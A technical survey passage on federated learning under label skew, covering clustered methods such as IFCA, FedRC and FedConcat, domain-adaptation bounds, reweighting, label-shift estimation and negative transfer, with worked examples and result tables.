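When only the labels are skewed, FedEM beats FedAvg on both local and balanced test data, so training several models does not have to lower balanced accuracy. Every client can contribute to every FedEM model, and predictions combine all the models, so clients can learn from each other's data. FedEM still has an eight-point accuracy gap between local and balanced data, whereas FedAvg has none.

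Another experiment shows how label skew and feature shift can hide differences between clients' label maps. When 100 clients differed only in their label maps, IFCA reached 77.9% globally, compared with 33.0% for FedAvg, so it could clearly distinguish the maps. When label skew and feature shift were added with the same number of clients, IFCA reached only 16.5%.

Using more groups raised local accuracy but lowered global accuracy. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of groups from three to five with all three shifts present, IFCA's local accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.1% to 45.4%, while its global accuracy fell from 16.5% to 11.1%. FeSEM gained almost ten points locally and lost two globally. Both methods showed the same pattern on Tiny-ImageNet.

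### Separating clients only when their labels conflict

Guo and colleagues propose a simple rule: clients should be in different groups if their labels conflict, and in the same group if they differ only in class shares or image style. Their method, FedRC, tries to achieve this by maximising the average over all examples of

log Σₖ ωᵢₖ · pₖ(y | x) / pₖ(y)

where the sum runs over the groups. Here pₖ(y | x) is the probability that group model k gives the correct label, pₖ(y) is that label's share of the group's data, and ωᵢₖ is client i's degree of membership in the group. A client's memberships add up to one.

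Dividing by pₖ(y) stops a group from attracting a class just because that class is already common there. Suppose a client has a picture of a truck. In group 1, half of the data are trucks and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.8, so the ratio is 1.6. In group 2, only 5% are trucks and the model gives "truck" 0.3, so the ratio is 6. IFCA's loss would favour group 1, but FedRC favours group 2, which makes trucks less rare there. If group 2 instead used a conflicting label for trucks and gave "truck" a probability of 0.001, the ratio would be 0.02, and FedRC would favour group 1.

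In each round, a client uses the ratio and its current memberships to calculate how strongly each of its examples belongs to each group. It averages these values to update its memberships, then trains every group's model on all its examples, weighting each example by how strongly it belongs to that group. The server averages the resulting models as in FedAvg.

The ratio resembles the logit adjustment in the section on classifier bias, but FedRC uses it only to assign data to groups. The models still train with ordinary cross-entropy. Any improvement in balance therefore comes from putting clients with different class shares in the same group.

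FedRC reached 62.7% accuracy locally and 63.8% globally on CIFAR-10 with all three shifts, and it separated the three label maps. When it started with four groups, one stayed almost empty, as expected if differences in class shares alone do not justify another group.

The ratio only partly explains this success. In a smaller test with 100 clients, FedRC scored 44.4% globally when clients could belong partly to several groups during training, but 20.5% when each client trained only its strongest group's model. Letting the groups share a feature extractor raised global accuracy from 44.4% to 54.5%, which fits the concern that separate groups have too little data to learn good features.

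### Small gains from perfect groups

Poor grouping explains some of these failures, but even recovering the intended groups may not help much. Ben Ali and colleagues compared IFCA with a server-side method that runs k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the clients' model weights. In their test of label skew, 48 clients fell into four groups, each with many images of two classes and few of the other eight. Both methods recovered the groups perfectly.

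| Dataset | One shared model | Grouped by weights | Grouped by loss (IFCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.7% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| KMNIST | 85.6% | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| MNIST | 91.7% | 92.0% | 88.6% |

Grouping clients by weights raised accuracy by at most about three points over the shared model, and grouping them by loss lowered it by up to about three. Grouping helped far more when clients had conflicting labels. In a test where each group had the labels of two MNIST digits swapped, grouping by weights raised accuracy from 75.2% to 91.6%.

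The paper does not give the class shares of its test data, but they probably matched each group's own. Models trained centrally on a skewed group's data scored 88.0% on Fashion-MNIST. In a separate test, where each group had rotated images but plenty of examples of every class, centrally trained models scored 84.0%. If the test data had been balanced, the skewed models should have scored lower than the others, because eight classes were rare in their training data. The 2025 follow-up also averages each group model's accuracy over its own clients' test sets, although it does not test label skew.

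If so, grouping brought little benefit even on a test that favours it, and accuracy on balanced data may have fallen without the scores showing it. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) also reports average accuracy over clients' test sets. In one of its settings, each intended group includes clients with five different label distributions, so a correct grouping would at least combine clients with different class shares.

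### When "global accuracy" rises with the skew

*Clust-PSI-PFL* measures how far a client's class shares differ from the overall ones with the Population Stability Index, a tool from credit scoring:

PSIᵢ = Σ (π(c) − πᵢ(c)) · log(π(c) / πᵢ(c))

Here π(c) is the share of class c in all clients' pooled data. The server describes each client by this total and its terms for each class, uses k-means to group clients with similar values, and trains one FedAvg model per group.

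The paper reports "global accuracy", but this is the average of the clients' accuracies on their own data, weighted by their amounts of data. These are the scores on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients:

| Data split | FedAvg | Clust-PSI-PFL |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 50 | 74% | 77% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.3 | 52% | 63% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.05 | 16% | 85% |
| Images sorted by class | 10% | 98% |

Central training on all the data scored 84%. Clust-PSI-PFL scores higher only when the skew is extreme, which suggests that the test has become easier. In the last row, each client has images of essentially one class, so a group model could score 100% on this measure by always predicting that class.

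The weighted average for FedAvg's single shared model is still close to balanced accuracy, so the two columns measure different things when the skew is strong. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues say their group models should generalise to the full population, but their score does not test that.

Clust-PSI-PFL's average accuracy also looks better when clients are weighted by how much data they have. At α = 0.05, it is 85% with that weighting but only 67% when clients count equally.

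### Grouping clients that complement each other

The same label counts can serve the opposite purpose. In *Astraea*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2019) put clients with different classes together so that each group's combined data are close to balanced. A client with classes 0 and 1, for example, could join one with classes 2 and 3. Intermediate components called mediators manage the groups:

1. A mediator selects clients whose combined class shares are close to uniform.
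2. The clients train one after another, each starting from the weights that the previous client produced.
3. The server averages the mediators' updates into one shared model.

Duan and colleagues measure balance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal class shares,

KL = Σ P(c) · log(C · P(c))

where P(c) is the share of class c in the group's combined data. It is zero for a perfectly balanced group. A client with two equally common classes out of ten has a divergence of log 5 ≈ 1.61, while five such clients with no classes in common have a combined divergence of zero. Astraea brought the mediators' average below 0.2, about the same as having 82% of the classes in equal amounts and none of the rest.

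Astraea scored 5.6 points higher than FedAvg on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits with a balanced test set, and 5.9 points higher on CINIC-10. It also needed 92% less communication than FedAvg to reach 75% accuracy on EMNIST.

Balanced groups may not explain all of these gains, because Astraea also creates altered copies of images from rare classes. In the EMNIST experiment, some letters were rare in the clients' combined data, and this imbalance had reduced FedAvg's accuracy by 7.9 points. When the combined data were balanced, random differences between clients' class shares had not reduced accuracy. The extra images may therefore account for much of the improvement. Training clients in sequence could also introduce a new bias, since later clients can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

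Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested two later methods that aim for variety when selecting clients for each round. FedCLS favours clients with complementary labels. HACCS groups clients with similar label counts, then draws participants from different groups to train one model. The grouping therefore helps cover all the classes, because the groups don't train separately.

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, HACCS and FedCLS both reached 46% accuracy, compared with FedAvg's 16%. On Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg did best with 68%, followed by HACCS with 61% and FedCLS with 53%. When each CIFAR-10 client had essentially one class, neither HACCS nor FedCLS exceeded 14%. Choosing varied clients therefore does not guarantee good balanced accuracy, especially if local training still makes their models diverge widely.

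Grouping cannot balance a class that is rare everywhere, which is why Astraea needs extra images. If clients label the same image differently, a model shared by a balanced group still has the same limit as the single model in the *FedRC* experiments.

Balanced grouping also requires information about clients' label shares, which may be sensitive. A clinic's label counts, for example, could reveal how many patients have a certain disease. FedRC needs similar counts to calculate pₖ(y), and Guo and colleagues tested adding random noise to them. With 100 clients and an average count of 45, noise with a standard deviation of 25 did not reduce global accuracy (47.1%, against 44.4% without noise). Accuracy fell to 37.0% at a standard deviation of 50 and to 28.2% at 100. With 300 clients, a standard deviation of 50 had only a slight effect, because the errors partly cancel when the server adds up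 more clients' counts.

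## Limits on transfer between groups with very different class shares

When balanced grouping is not possible, a group whose model rarely recognises trucks may try to use the model or data of a group that has many trucks in its data. Research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another, gives limits that hold for any method of doing this. The source is the distribution that supplies the labelled data, and the target is the distribution where the model has to work, such as another group's data or a balanced test set.

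### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result, which is for problems with two classes. For any model h in a family of models H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d + λ

The source error is the share of source examples that h labels wrongly, which a group can measure on its own held-out data.

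The divergence d measures how different the source and target inputs are for models in H. Any two of these models disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest possible difference between those shares. If two models disagree on 10% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs, d is at least 0.6. In practice, researchers estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

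The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can reach. It can be close to zero under label skew, because one model can label both groups' data correctly, but it can be large under concept shift. For example, if two groups have the same inputs but opposite labels, every model's two errors add up to 1. Measuring λ requires labelled target data, which the groups may not have.

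The proof compares h with h\*, the model that achieves λ:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h\* disagree.
2. That share is at most d/2 higher than the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
3. On source inputs, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their source errors.

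Adding these up gives the bound. When d comes from a finite sample, the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The Gaussian example from the section on classifier bias shows how loose the bound can be. The source is a client with a 95/5 prior, the target is balanced data, and H contains every rule that picks class B above some threshold. The model is the best one for the source:

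| Class centres | Source error | ½ · d | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 4.0% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| −3 and +3 | 0.1% | 44.9% | 0.2% | 45.2% | 0.3% |

In the second row, the bound allows an error of 45%, but the model is almost perfect on the target. The divergence is larger than in the first row because the classes overlap less, so a change in class shares alters the input distribution more. A large bound therefore means only that the theory does not guarantee low error.

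Better algorithms cannot remove the need for such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered methods that have labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. They proved that neither a small divergence nor a small λ guarantees success by itself, even if each input has the same label in both groups.

In one example, source and target inputs alternate along a line at tiny intervals, and every source input has label 0 while every target input has label 1. For models that split the line at a threshold, the divergence is almost zero, and each group has a perfect model. But λ is almost 1, and a model trained on the source is wrong on nearly the whole target. The theorems concern the worst case, so transfer can still work for a particular pair of groups.

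### Reweighting and its cost

Pure label skew gives the groups more to work with, because each class looks the same everywhere. Let p(y) be the source's class shares and q(y) the target's. If each source example counts with weight

w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

then the expected loss on the source equals the loss on the target, since p(y) · w(y) = q(y). These are called importance weights.

The cost is that a few examples can end up with most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this as the number of examples drawn directly from the target that would give an equally precise average:

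effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where the sums run over the examples. Suppose a client has 1,000 examples in two classes, 10 of them in the rare class, and the target is balanced. Each rare example has weight 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each common one 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 25,250, so the effective sample size is about 40.

| Share of the rare class | Rare examples | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
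|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | none |

When a class is very rare, the effective sample size is about four times the number of rare examples, no matter how many common examples there are. When a class is missing, its weight is undefined, so reweighting the group's own data cannot help, just as the logit correction could not.

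One group's data can make up for what another group's data lacks. *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (2024) proposes FedPALS, in which the server weights clients in the average so that their combined class shares are close to the target's. FedPALS also penalises weightings with a small effective sample size, which is 1 / Σ(aᵢ² / nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of examples client i has, aᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to one.

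Suppose one client has 900 examples, 95% from class A and 5% from class B, and another has 100 examples with the proportions reversed. FedAvg would weight the clients 0.9 and 0.1, so 86% of the combined data would be class A. Weighting the clients equally gives a 50/50 mix and an effective sample size of 360. Reweighting the first client's data alone to the same mix would give an effective sample size of 171. However, if clients take many steps between rounds, averaging their models in these proportions only approximates training on the reweighted data.

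### Estimating unknown class shares

For a balanced test set, q(y) is known to be 1/C. For another group's unlabelled data, q(y) has to be estimated, and counting a model's predictions is not enough if the model is biased. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease. If it flags 5% of patients in January, the true rate is probably higher, because the model's predictions still reflect the low rate in the training data.

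Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the model's error rates to correct the count. Under label skew, the chance that the model predicts class i for an example of class j is the same in both groups. So

share of target predictions for class i = Σ P(predict i | true class j) · q(j)

with the sum running over the classes j. The source group measures the probabilities on held-out labelled data, the target group counts the model's predictions, and solving the equations gives q.

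In the Gaussian example, the 95/5 client's model predicts B for 31.8% of B examples and 0.7% of A examples. If it predicts B for 16.3% of another group's inputs, then 0.163 = 0.318 · q(B) + 0.007 · (1 − q(B)), where q(B) is the true share of B in that group. This gives a q(B) of about 50%, roughly three times the predicted share. The target group has to share only its prediction counts, not its inputs.

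The method depends on three conditions:

- Each class looks the same in both groups.
- Every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The confusion matrix, the table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class, is invertible, so that the equations have one solution.

Group models can easily break the assumptions that the training data includes every test class and that the confusion matrix is invertible. If a lung hospital's training data contains no fractures, its model assigns every fracture to some lung condition, and the equations then produce wrong shares for the classes it was trained on. If a model was trained on a class but never predicts it, the matrix has a row of zeros and is not invertible. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of hard predictions in that case.

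Rare classes make the estimated weights less precise even when all three conditions hold. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of these weights that grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. For a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest source class. With ten equally common classes, 1/σ² is 100, but if the rarest class has a share of 1%, it is 10,000.

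### Why aligning features can backfire

Many methods try to reduce the divergence by learning features that have the same distribution in both groups, rather than by reweighting examples. A common approach is to train a second network to predict which group a feature vector came from, while training the feature extractor to make that prediction as hard as possible.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this conflicts with accuracy when class shares differ:

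source error + target error ≥ ½ · (D(labels) − D(features))²

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. D(labels) compares the two groups' class shares, and D(features) compares their feature distributions. The result holds for two classes when each input has one fixed label within its group, both groups use the same classifier on the features, and D(labels) is at least as large as D(features). It still holds if each group has its own feature extractor.

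If the features have the same distribution in both groups, a shared classifier predicts class B equally often in both. Suppose B makes up 5% of one group and 95% of the other. If the classifier predicts B for 5% of inputs, it misclassifies at least 90% of the second group. If it predicts B for 50%, it misclassifies at least 45% of each group. The two error rates always add up to at least 0.90. The theorem gives a weaker minimum of 0.36. If the features are not aligned, a threshold of 0 in the Gaussian example gives an error rate of 0.16 in each group, or 0.32 in total.

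In the extreme case, one group has only class A and the other only class B. The label distance is then 1, and by the theorem the total error after perfect alignment is at least 0.5. The actual total is exactly 1, because the classifier predicts B for the same share r of inputs in both groups, giving an error of r in the first and 1 − r in the second. Its average accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as guessing.

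The counting argument extends to more classes and groups. Suppose K groups divide the classes between them and their features match perfectly. The classifier's accuracy in a group cannot exceed the share of its predictions that fall in that group's classes. Because the features match, these shares are the same whichever group's data the classifier is given. They add up to one, so accuracy averages at most 1/K over the groups. Separate group models, each trained only on its own group's classes, have the same upper limit, so perfect alignment would remove any advantage of a shared model.

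Alignment can also fail when class shares are equal. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5, while the target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both groups correctly. Moving the source up by one and the target down by one aligns them perfectly between 0 and 1, but gives them opposite labels everywhere. Any model's source and target errors on the aligned inputs then add up to 1, even though the class shares are equal and the lower bound is zero.

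Zhao and colleagues also trained an alignment method on pairs of digit datasets with different class shares. Accuracy on the target rose for about the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in how the digits look, so the decline could have other causes. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that combine alignment with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ.

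Under pure label skew, each class has the same feature distribution in both groups, and only the mix of classes differs. Aligning the overall feature distributions then forces some examples of one class to match examples of another, such as one group's cats with the other group's trucks. Aligning each class separately avoids this, but it requires labels or good guesses at them in both groups, and a class missing from one group can't be aligned.

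### Aligning features across six skin-image centres

Real groups usually have feature shift as well as label skew, and alignment can help reduce the feature shift. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* tests this on FedISIC, a set of skin-lesion images in eight classes from six centres. Each centre has between 437 and 12,413 images. One class makes up 94% of the data at client 2, and client 5 has only three of the eight classes.

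All clients start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In the proposed method, PAFP, each client adds its own alignment modules in front of the layers that it trains. A penalty pulls the mean and variance of the client's features towards a running average over all clients. A variant, PAFP-alt, trains the shared layers in most rounds and the client's own modules in every tenth round. The authors repeated each experiment five times and tested every client's model after local training. These are the balanced accuracies:

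| Client | Images | Trained alone | FedAvg | PAFP | PAFP-alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 3,954 | 75.5% | 55.9% | 76.5% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 3,359 | 70.7% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 2,258 | 70.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 814 | 64.2% | 23.6% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 437 | 35.7% | 55.6% | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| Mean over clients | | 66.1% | 56.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

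PAFP-alt has the highest mean, but its 1.5-point lead over training alone is within the variation between runs and comes entirely from client 6, which has the fewest images and gains 27 points. The other five clients do worse than they would alone, by 3.6 points on average. Scores are more equal across clients with PAFP-alt, ranging from 63% to 77%, compared with 36% to 80% for training alone.

Alignment may not be the reason for the losses at the larger centres. When clients trained only the last two blocks of the network, without alignment modules, clients 3 and 4 scored 63.1% and 65.9%, about the same as with PAFP. The mean over clients was 62.3% without the modules and almost five points higher with them. But the modules also give each client its own extra parameters, and the comparison doesn't include the modules without the alignment penalty. The gain could therefore come from personalisation.

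These results are consistent with the lower bound. PAFP matches only means and variances, so the feature distributions can still differ, and local training gives each client a somewhat different classifier.

The scores also don't measure whether clients learned about the classes missing from their data. Client 5 trained a model alone on three of the eight classes, so that model could score at most 37.5% on a balanced test of all eight. It scored 64.2%, so the balanced accuracy must cover only the classes that a client has.

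Adding a separate layer meant to correct label skew by letting each client rescale and shift its logits lowered PAFP's mean from 67.0% to 64.1%. The layer may have had little left to correct, because the training loss already weighted classes by their frequency at each client.

### Negative transfer

When taking part in federated learning makes a client's model worse than training alone, the result is negative transfer. The usual measure for client k is

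Δₖ = accuracy with federated learning − accuracy when trained alone

with a negative value meaning harm. On FedISIC, FedAvg's Δ was −41 points for client 5 and +20 for client 6. FedAvg scored below training alone at five of the six clients, although at client 1 the difference was only 0.2 points. A three-class client that always predicted one class would have a balanced accuracy of 33%, so client 5's model, at 23.6%, was worse than that.

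Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, measured even larger losses on CIFAR-10 with six clients:

| α | Trained alone | FedAvg | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.6% | 22.4% | −55 points |
| 0.3 | 66.7% | 31.3% | −35 points |
| 0.5 | 62.7% | 34.3% | −28 points |

Two features of the experiment exaggerate the harm. Each client's test data had the same skew as its training data, which favours models trained alone. Training also lasted only five rounds, with two passes over the local data in each. FedAvg's 34.3% at α = 0.5 is far below the 58.1% that Diao and colleagues measured with many more clients, so the shared model had probably not converged. On balanced data, the ranking of the shared model and those trained alone could easily reverse.

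In Nguyen and colleagues' own method, each client gives less weight to outside predictions that strongly contradict its own model. The method's average Δ on CIFAR-10 was between −0.3 and −0.2 points at every α. Clients therefore avoided almost all the harm but, on average, gained nothing from other clients' data.

Which clients' updates are used can matter more than how much data those clients have. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, trained a CIFAR-10 model for a learner that needed only four classes. Some of the 20 clients had those four classes and the rest had only the other six. With four clients per round, random selection gave 14.8% accuracy on the learner's data, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Selecting clients with similar class shares gave 80.1%. With ten clients per round, no method exceeded 56.1%, probably because clients without the learner's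 classes then had to take part.

The experiment shows that irrelevant clients do harm, but it has no model trained only on the learner's data, so it does not show whether the learner would have done better alone. The learner's test also covers only its own four classes. Selecting similar clients raises the score on that test in the same way as clustered federated learning does, but the resulting model would have learned little about the other six classes.

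Xie and colleagues' method instead measures each client's usefulness directly. In every round, the server removes one client at a time from the average and checks how much the loss rises on a small labelled set from the target. Clients whose removal raises the loss most get the most weight. About 50 labelled examples were enough, but ten were not. With overlapping classes at α = 0.1 and five clients per round, the method reached over 90%, compared with 80.6% for selection by similar class shares. With a balanced labelled set, the same procedure would favour clients that improve balanced accuracy, although the paper does not test this.

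Negative transfer may also have causes other than label skew. Kabgere and SS (2026), in *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn from linked data, such as papers that cite each other. One client with an unusual pattern of links lost more than half of its achievable accuracy by joining the federation, a loss that average accuracy over all clients could hide. Yet when they changed only the links, they found no significant effect, so the cause remains unclear. The best of their five remedies beat a tuned baseline, but its advantage disappeared against an equally strong correction that ignored the links. A method meant to prevent negative transfer therefore needs to be compared with an equally strong method that does not use its special information.

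### What groups need to have in common

Two groups with different classes may together have all the data that a balanced classifier needs, but their models' outputs are not on the same scale. Each model's logits include a term that is the same for all its classes but depends on the input and differs between models. A model trained only on cats and dogs can give a picture of a truck a 90% probability of being a dog, because its probabilities must sum to one. Averaging the models' weights or predictions does not solve this.

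A model can learn to separate two classes that no client holds together if each appears alongside a shared third class. Suppose group 1 has classes A and B, and group 2 has B and C. With the priors subtracted, the first group's model gives log p(x | B) − log p(x | A), and the second's gives log p(x | C) − log p(x | B). Adding the two cancels B and compares C with A. If the classes are unit-variance Gaussians centred at −1, +1 and +3, the two differences are 2x and 2x − 4. Their sum is 4x − 4, which puts the threshold between A and C at 1, halfway between their means.

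This works only if both models give accurate probabilities for all inputs, including those from classes they were not trained on. The formulas in the Gaussian example hold everywhere, but a neural network may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Groups that share more classes depend less on such extrapolation.

Even if groups have no class in common, the server can compare all their classes through feature statistics when every group uses the same feature extractor, as in Luo and colleagues' CCVR. But the extractor must separate classes that never occur in the same group, and local training on either group does not directly produce that separation. A pretrained extractor may already separate them.

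Outside data can let groups make comparisons that none could make alone. Labelled examples are the most useful, and a few can make a clear difference, as in the earlier test that retrained a classifier on 20 images per class. Unlabelled examples let the groups compare their models on the same inputs, but if one model predicts "dog" and the other "truck", the image alone does not show which prediction is correct.

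## Combining group models by averaging weights or joining features

Suppose one group's model recognises only aeroplanes and birds, and another's only cars and trucks. The simplest way to get one model for all four classes is to average the two models' weights, as FedAvg does with clients' models. Diao and colleagues tried this with two CIFAR-10 clients, each holding one of these pairs of classes. In each of two rounds, both clients started from the same weights and made ten passes over their own images. Local training raised each model's accuracy on its own classes, and averaging then lowered it sharply.

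A shared starting point was enough for averaging to work with McMahan and colleagues' digit models, but not here. Averaging can erase useful features even in a single neuron. Suppose the neuron outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Training on one client's data gives it weights (1, −1), so it responds when x₁ is larger than x₂. Training on the other client's data gives it weights (−1, 1), so it responds when x₂ is larger. The averaged neuron has weights (0, 0) and outputs zero for every image, so both clients' features are lost.

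### Client drift

During local training, each client's weights move towards the values that best fit its own data. Because of this movement, called client drift, the averaged weights can differ from those that best fit all the clients' data combined, even in a very simple model.

Take a model with one weight, w. Client 1's loss is 4.5(w − 1)² and client 2's is 0.5(w + 1)², so their best values are 1 and −1. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.8, because client 1's loss rises faster when w moves away from its best value. With a learning rate of 0.1, FedAvg settles at these values:

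| Local steps per round | Final value of w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.00 |

With one step per round, FedAvg finds the best value. With 100 steps, each client reaches its own optimum in every round, and the average is the midpoint between the two optima. More rounds do not help, because the two clients' movements cancel out at these values.

FedProx and MOON are designed to keep each client's model close to the shared model. FedProx adds a penalty to the local loss for moving away from the shared model's weights, and MOON penalises features that differ from the shared model's. Neither improved accuracy in Diao and colleagues' test with 40 CIFAR-10 clients holding two classes each, where FedAvg reached 53.6%, FedProx 53.1% and MOON 53.4%. The FedProx penalties they tried were small (0.001 and 0.01), but a stronger penalty would also slow learning.

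### Weight divergence and a small shared dataset

*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) explains FedAvg's loss of accuracy by how far its weights end up from those of a model trained on pooled data. Lecture slides from the University at Buffalo describe the comparison: both models start from the same weights, and the difference between them is taken relative to the pooled model's weights. In symbols,

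weight divergence = ‖w(FedAvg) − w(pooled)‖ / ‖w(pooled)‖

The paper links this divergence to the distance between a client's class shares and those of the whole population, which it calls the earth mover's distance. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) defines it as

distance = Σ |πᵢ(c) − π(c)|

with the sum running over the classes. It is 0 if client i has the same class shares as the population and 2 if they have no class in common. With ten equally common classes, the distance is 1.8 for a client with one class and 1.6 for a client with two equally common classes. FedAvg's accuracy also fell less with two classes per client than with one, according to the slides. In the 2020 paper's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, federated accuracy came close to that of central training when clients' class shares were nearly the same.

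In the 2018 paper, accuracy fell by up to about 55%. The paper's remedy is to give every client a copy of the same small dataset. Sharing 5% of the data this way raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30%.

Such a small dataset can help this much because every client receives all of it. Suppose ten clients have 5,000 images each, all from one class, and each also receives the same 2,500 balanced images. The shared images equal only 5% of the clients' combined data but make up a third of what each client trains on, so the distance falls from 1.8 to 1.2. With 100 clients of 500 images each, the same 2,500 images would make up five sixths of each client's training data, and the distance would fall to 0.3. Every client would also have examples of every class, which removes the missing-class problem. However, this method requires labelled images that all clients may see, and federated learning is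 often used because nobody can provide them.

The distance between class shares does not alone determine the loss of accuracy. Hsu and colleagues greatly improved FedAvg by adding momentum at the server, without changing the clients' data. Weight divergence is also an imperfect measure of harm. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its predictions, so two models can have very different weights and still work equally well.

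### Joining feature extractors

In the neuron example, keeping both neurons instead of averaging them would preserve both features. Diao and colleagues' method, FedConcat, does this with whole feature extractors:

1. The server uses k-means to group clients with similar class shares.
2. Each group trains its own model with FedAvg.
3. The server joins the groups' feature extractors side by side. If each of five extractors outputs 100 numbers for an image, the joined extractor outputs 500.
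4. All clients together train one new classifier on the joined features, again with FedAvg, while the extractors stay fixed.

The grouping in the first step keeps the skew inside each group, as clustered federated learning usually does. But the final classifier learns from every client, so it can compare classes that never occur in the same group. Drift is also less of a problem in the last step, because the classifier is a single layer and each client takes only three training steps per round, compared with about 200 when it trains a whole model.

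Clients may not want to reveal their class shares, so a variant, FedConcat-ID, estimates them by giving each client's first-round model 10,000 images of random noise and averaging its predicted probabilities. Noise contains no evidence for any class, so the predictions mostly reflect the model's bias towards the client's common classes. The variant reached 56.5% on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, close to the 56.9% reached with the true class shares. This also means that an ordinary model update reveals roughly which classes a client has.

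#### Accuracy and model size

These are the shared models' accuracies when FedConcat and FedAvg use the same amount of communication:

| Dataset and split | FedAvg | FedConcat | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 53.6% | 56.9% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 53.0% | 57.7% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 59.9% | 64.2% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100, two classes per client | 8.4% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
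| CIFAR-100, three classes per client | 21.6% | 34.4% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 52.4% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, two classes per client | 3.1% | 4.3% | 49.9% |

Diao and colleagues tested one shared model on the whole test set. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equally many test images of each class, so the scores on these datasets are balanced accuracies. FedConcat improved them, but it closed only a fifth of the gap to pooled training on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, and about a sixth on CIFAR-100. On easier images, it sometimes brought no gain. At α = 0.1, FedConcat scored 83.2% on SVHN, compared with 84.0% for FedAvg.

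The small number of groups may explain part of the low CIFAR-100 score. The experiment split 200 clients into only two groups because the network, a ResNet-50, needs a lot of memory. Each group still contained clients with many different pairs of classes, so averaging within a group had much the same problem as averaging over all clients.

FedConcat's final model is larger than FedAvg's, so Diao and colleagues also tested FedAvg with an equally large network. With two CIFAR-10 classes per client, this raised FedAvg's accuracy only from 53.6% to 54.2%, while FedConcat scored 64.0%, so size alone doesn't explain FedConcat's lead. However, FedConcat sends smaller models during most of its training, so it could train its extractors for 200 additional rounds with the same amount of communication, while FedAvg trained for 50 rounds in total. At α = 0.5, FedConcat's lead was smaller, at 67.9% to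 65.3%.

The new classifier does not fully explain FedConcat's advantage either. When Diao and colleagues used very few groups, FedConcat still trained the last layer separately but performed only about as well as FedAvg. Using too many groups also reduced performance, because each extractor then had too little data. Joining one extractor per client, without grouping, made training unstable and lowered accuracy.

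#### The cost of joining

With K groups, the final model has K extractors, and every image has to pass through all of them. Five groups therefore need about five times the memory and computation of one group's model. Over the whole of training, each client sends and receives

2·Tₑ·w + K·w + 2·T_c·K·c·w

weights. Here w is the size of one group's model, c is the classifier's share of it, and Tₑ and T_c are the numbers of rounds for the extractors and the final classifier. The middle term is a single download of all the extractors. In the first CIFAR-10 comparison, 31 rounds for the extractors and 200 for the classifier cost about as much as 50 rounds of FedAvg.

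With ResNet-50, a larger network, the group models overfitted, some groups had very few clients, and the final classifier was slow to train. To address this, Diao and colleagues used stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), moved clients out of oversized groups, and initialised the final classifier from the groups' own classifiers. This initialisation is equivalent to summing the group models' logits.

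FedConcat does not work when each client has only one class. Grouping clients by their class proportions then puts clients with the same class together, so each group's model can predict its one class without learning features that describe the image. Joining the groups' features therefore adds little.

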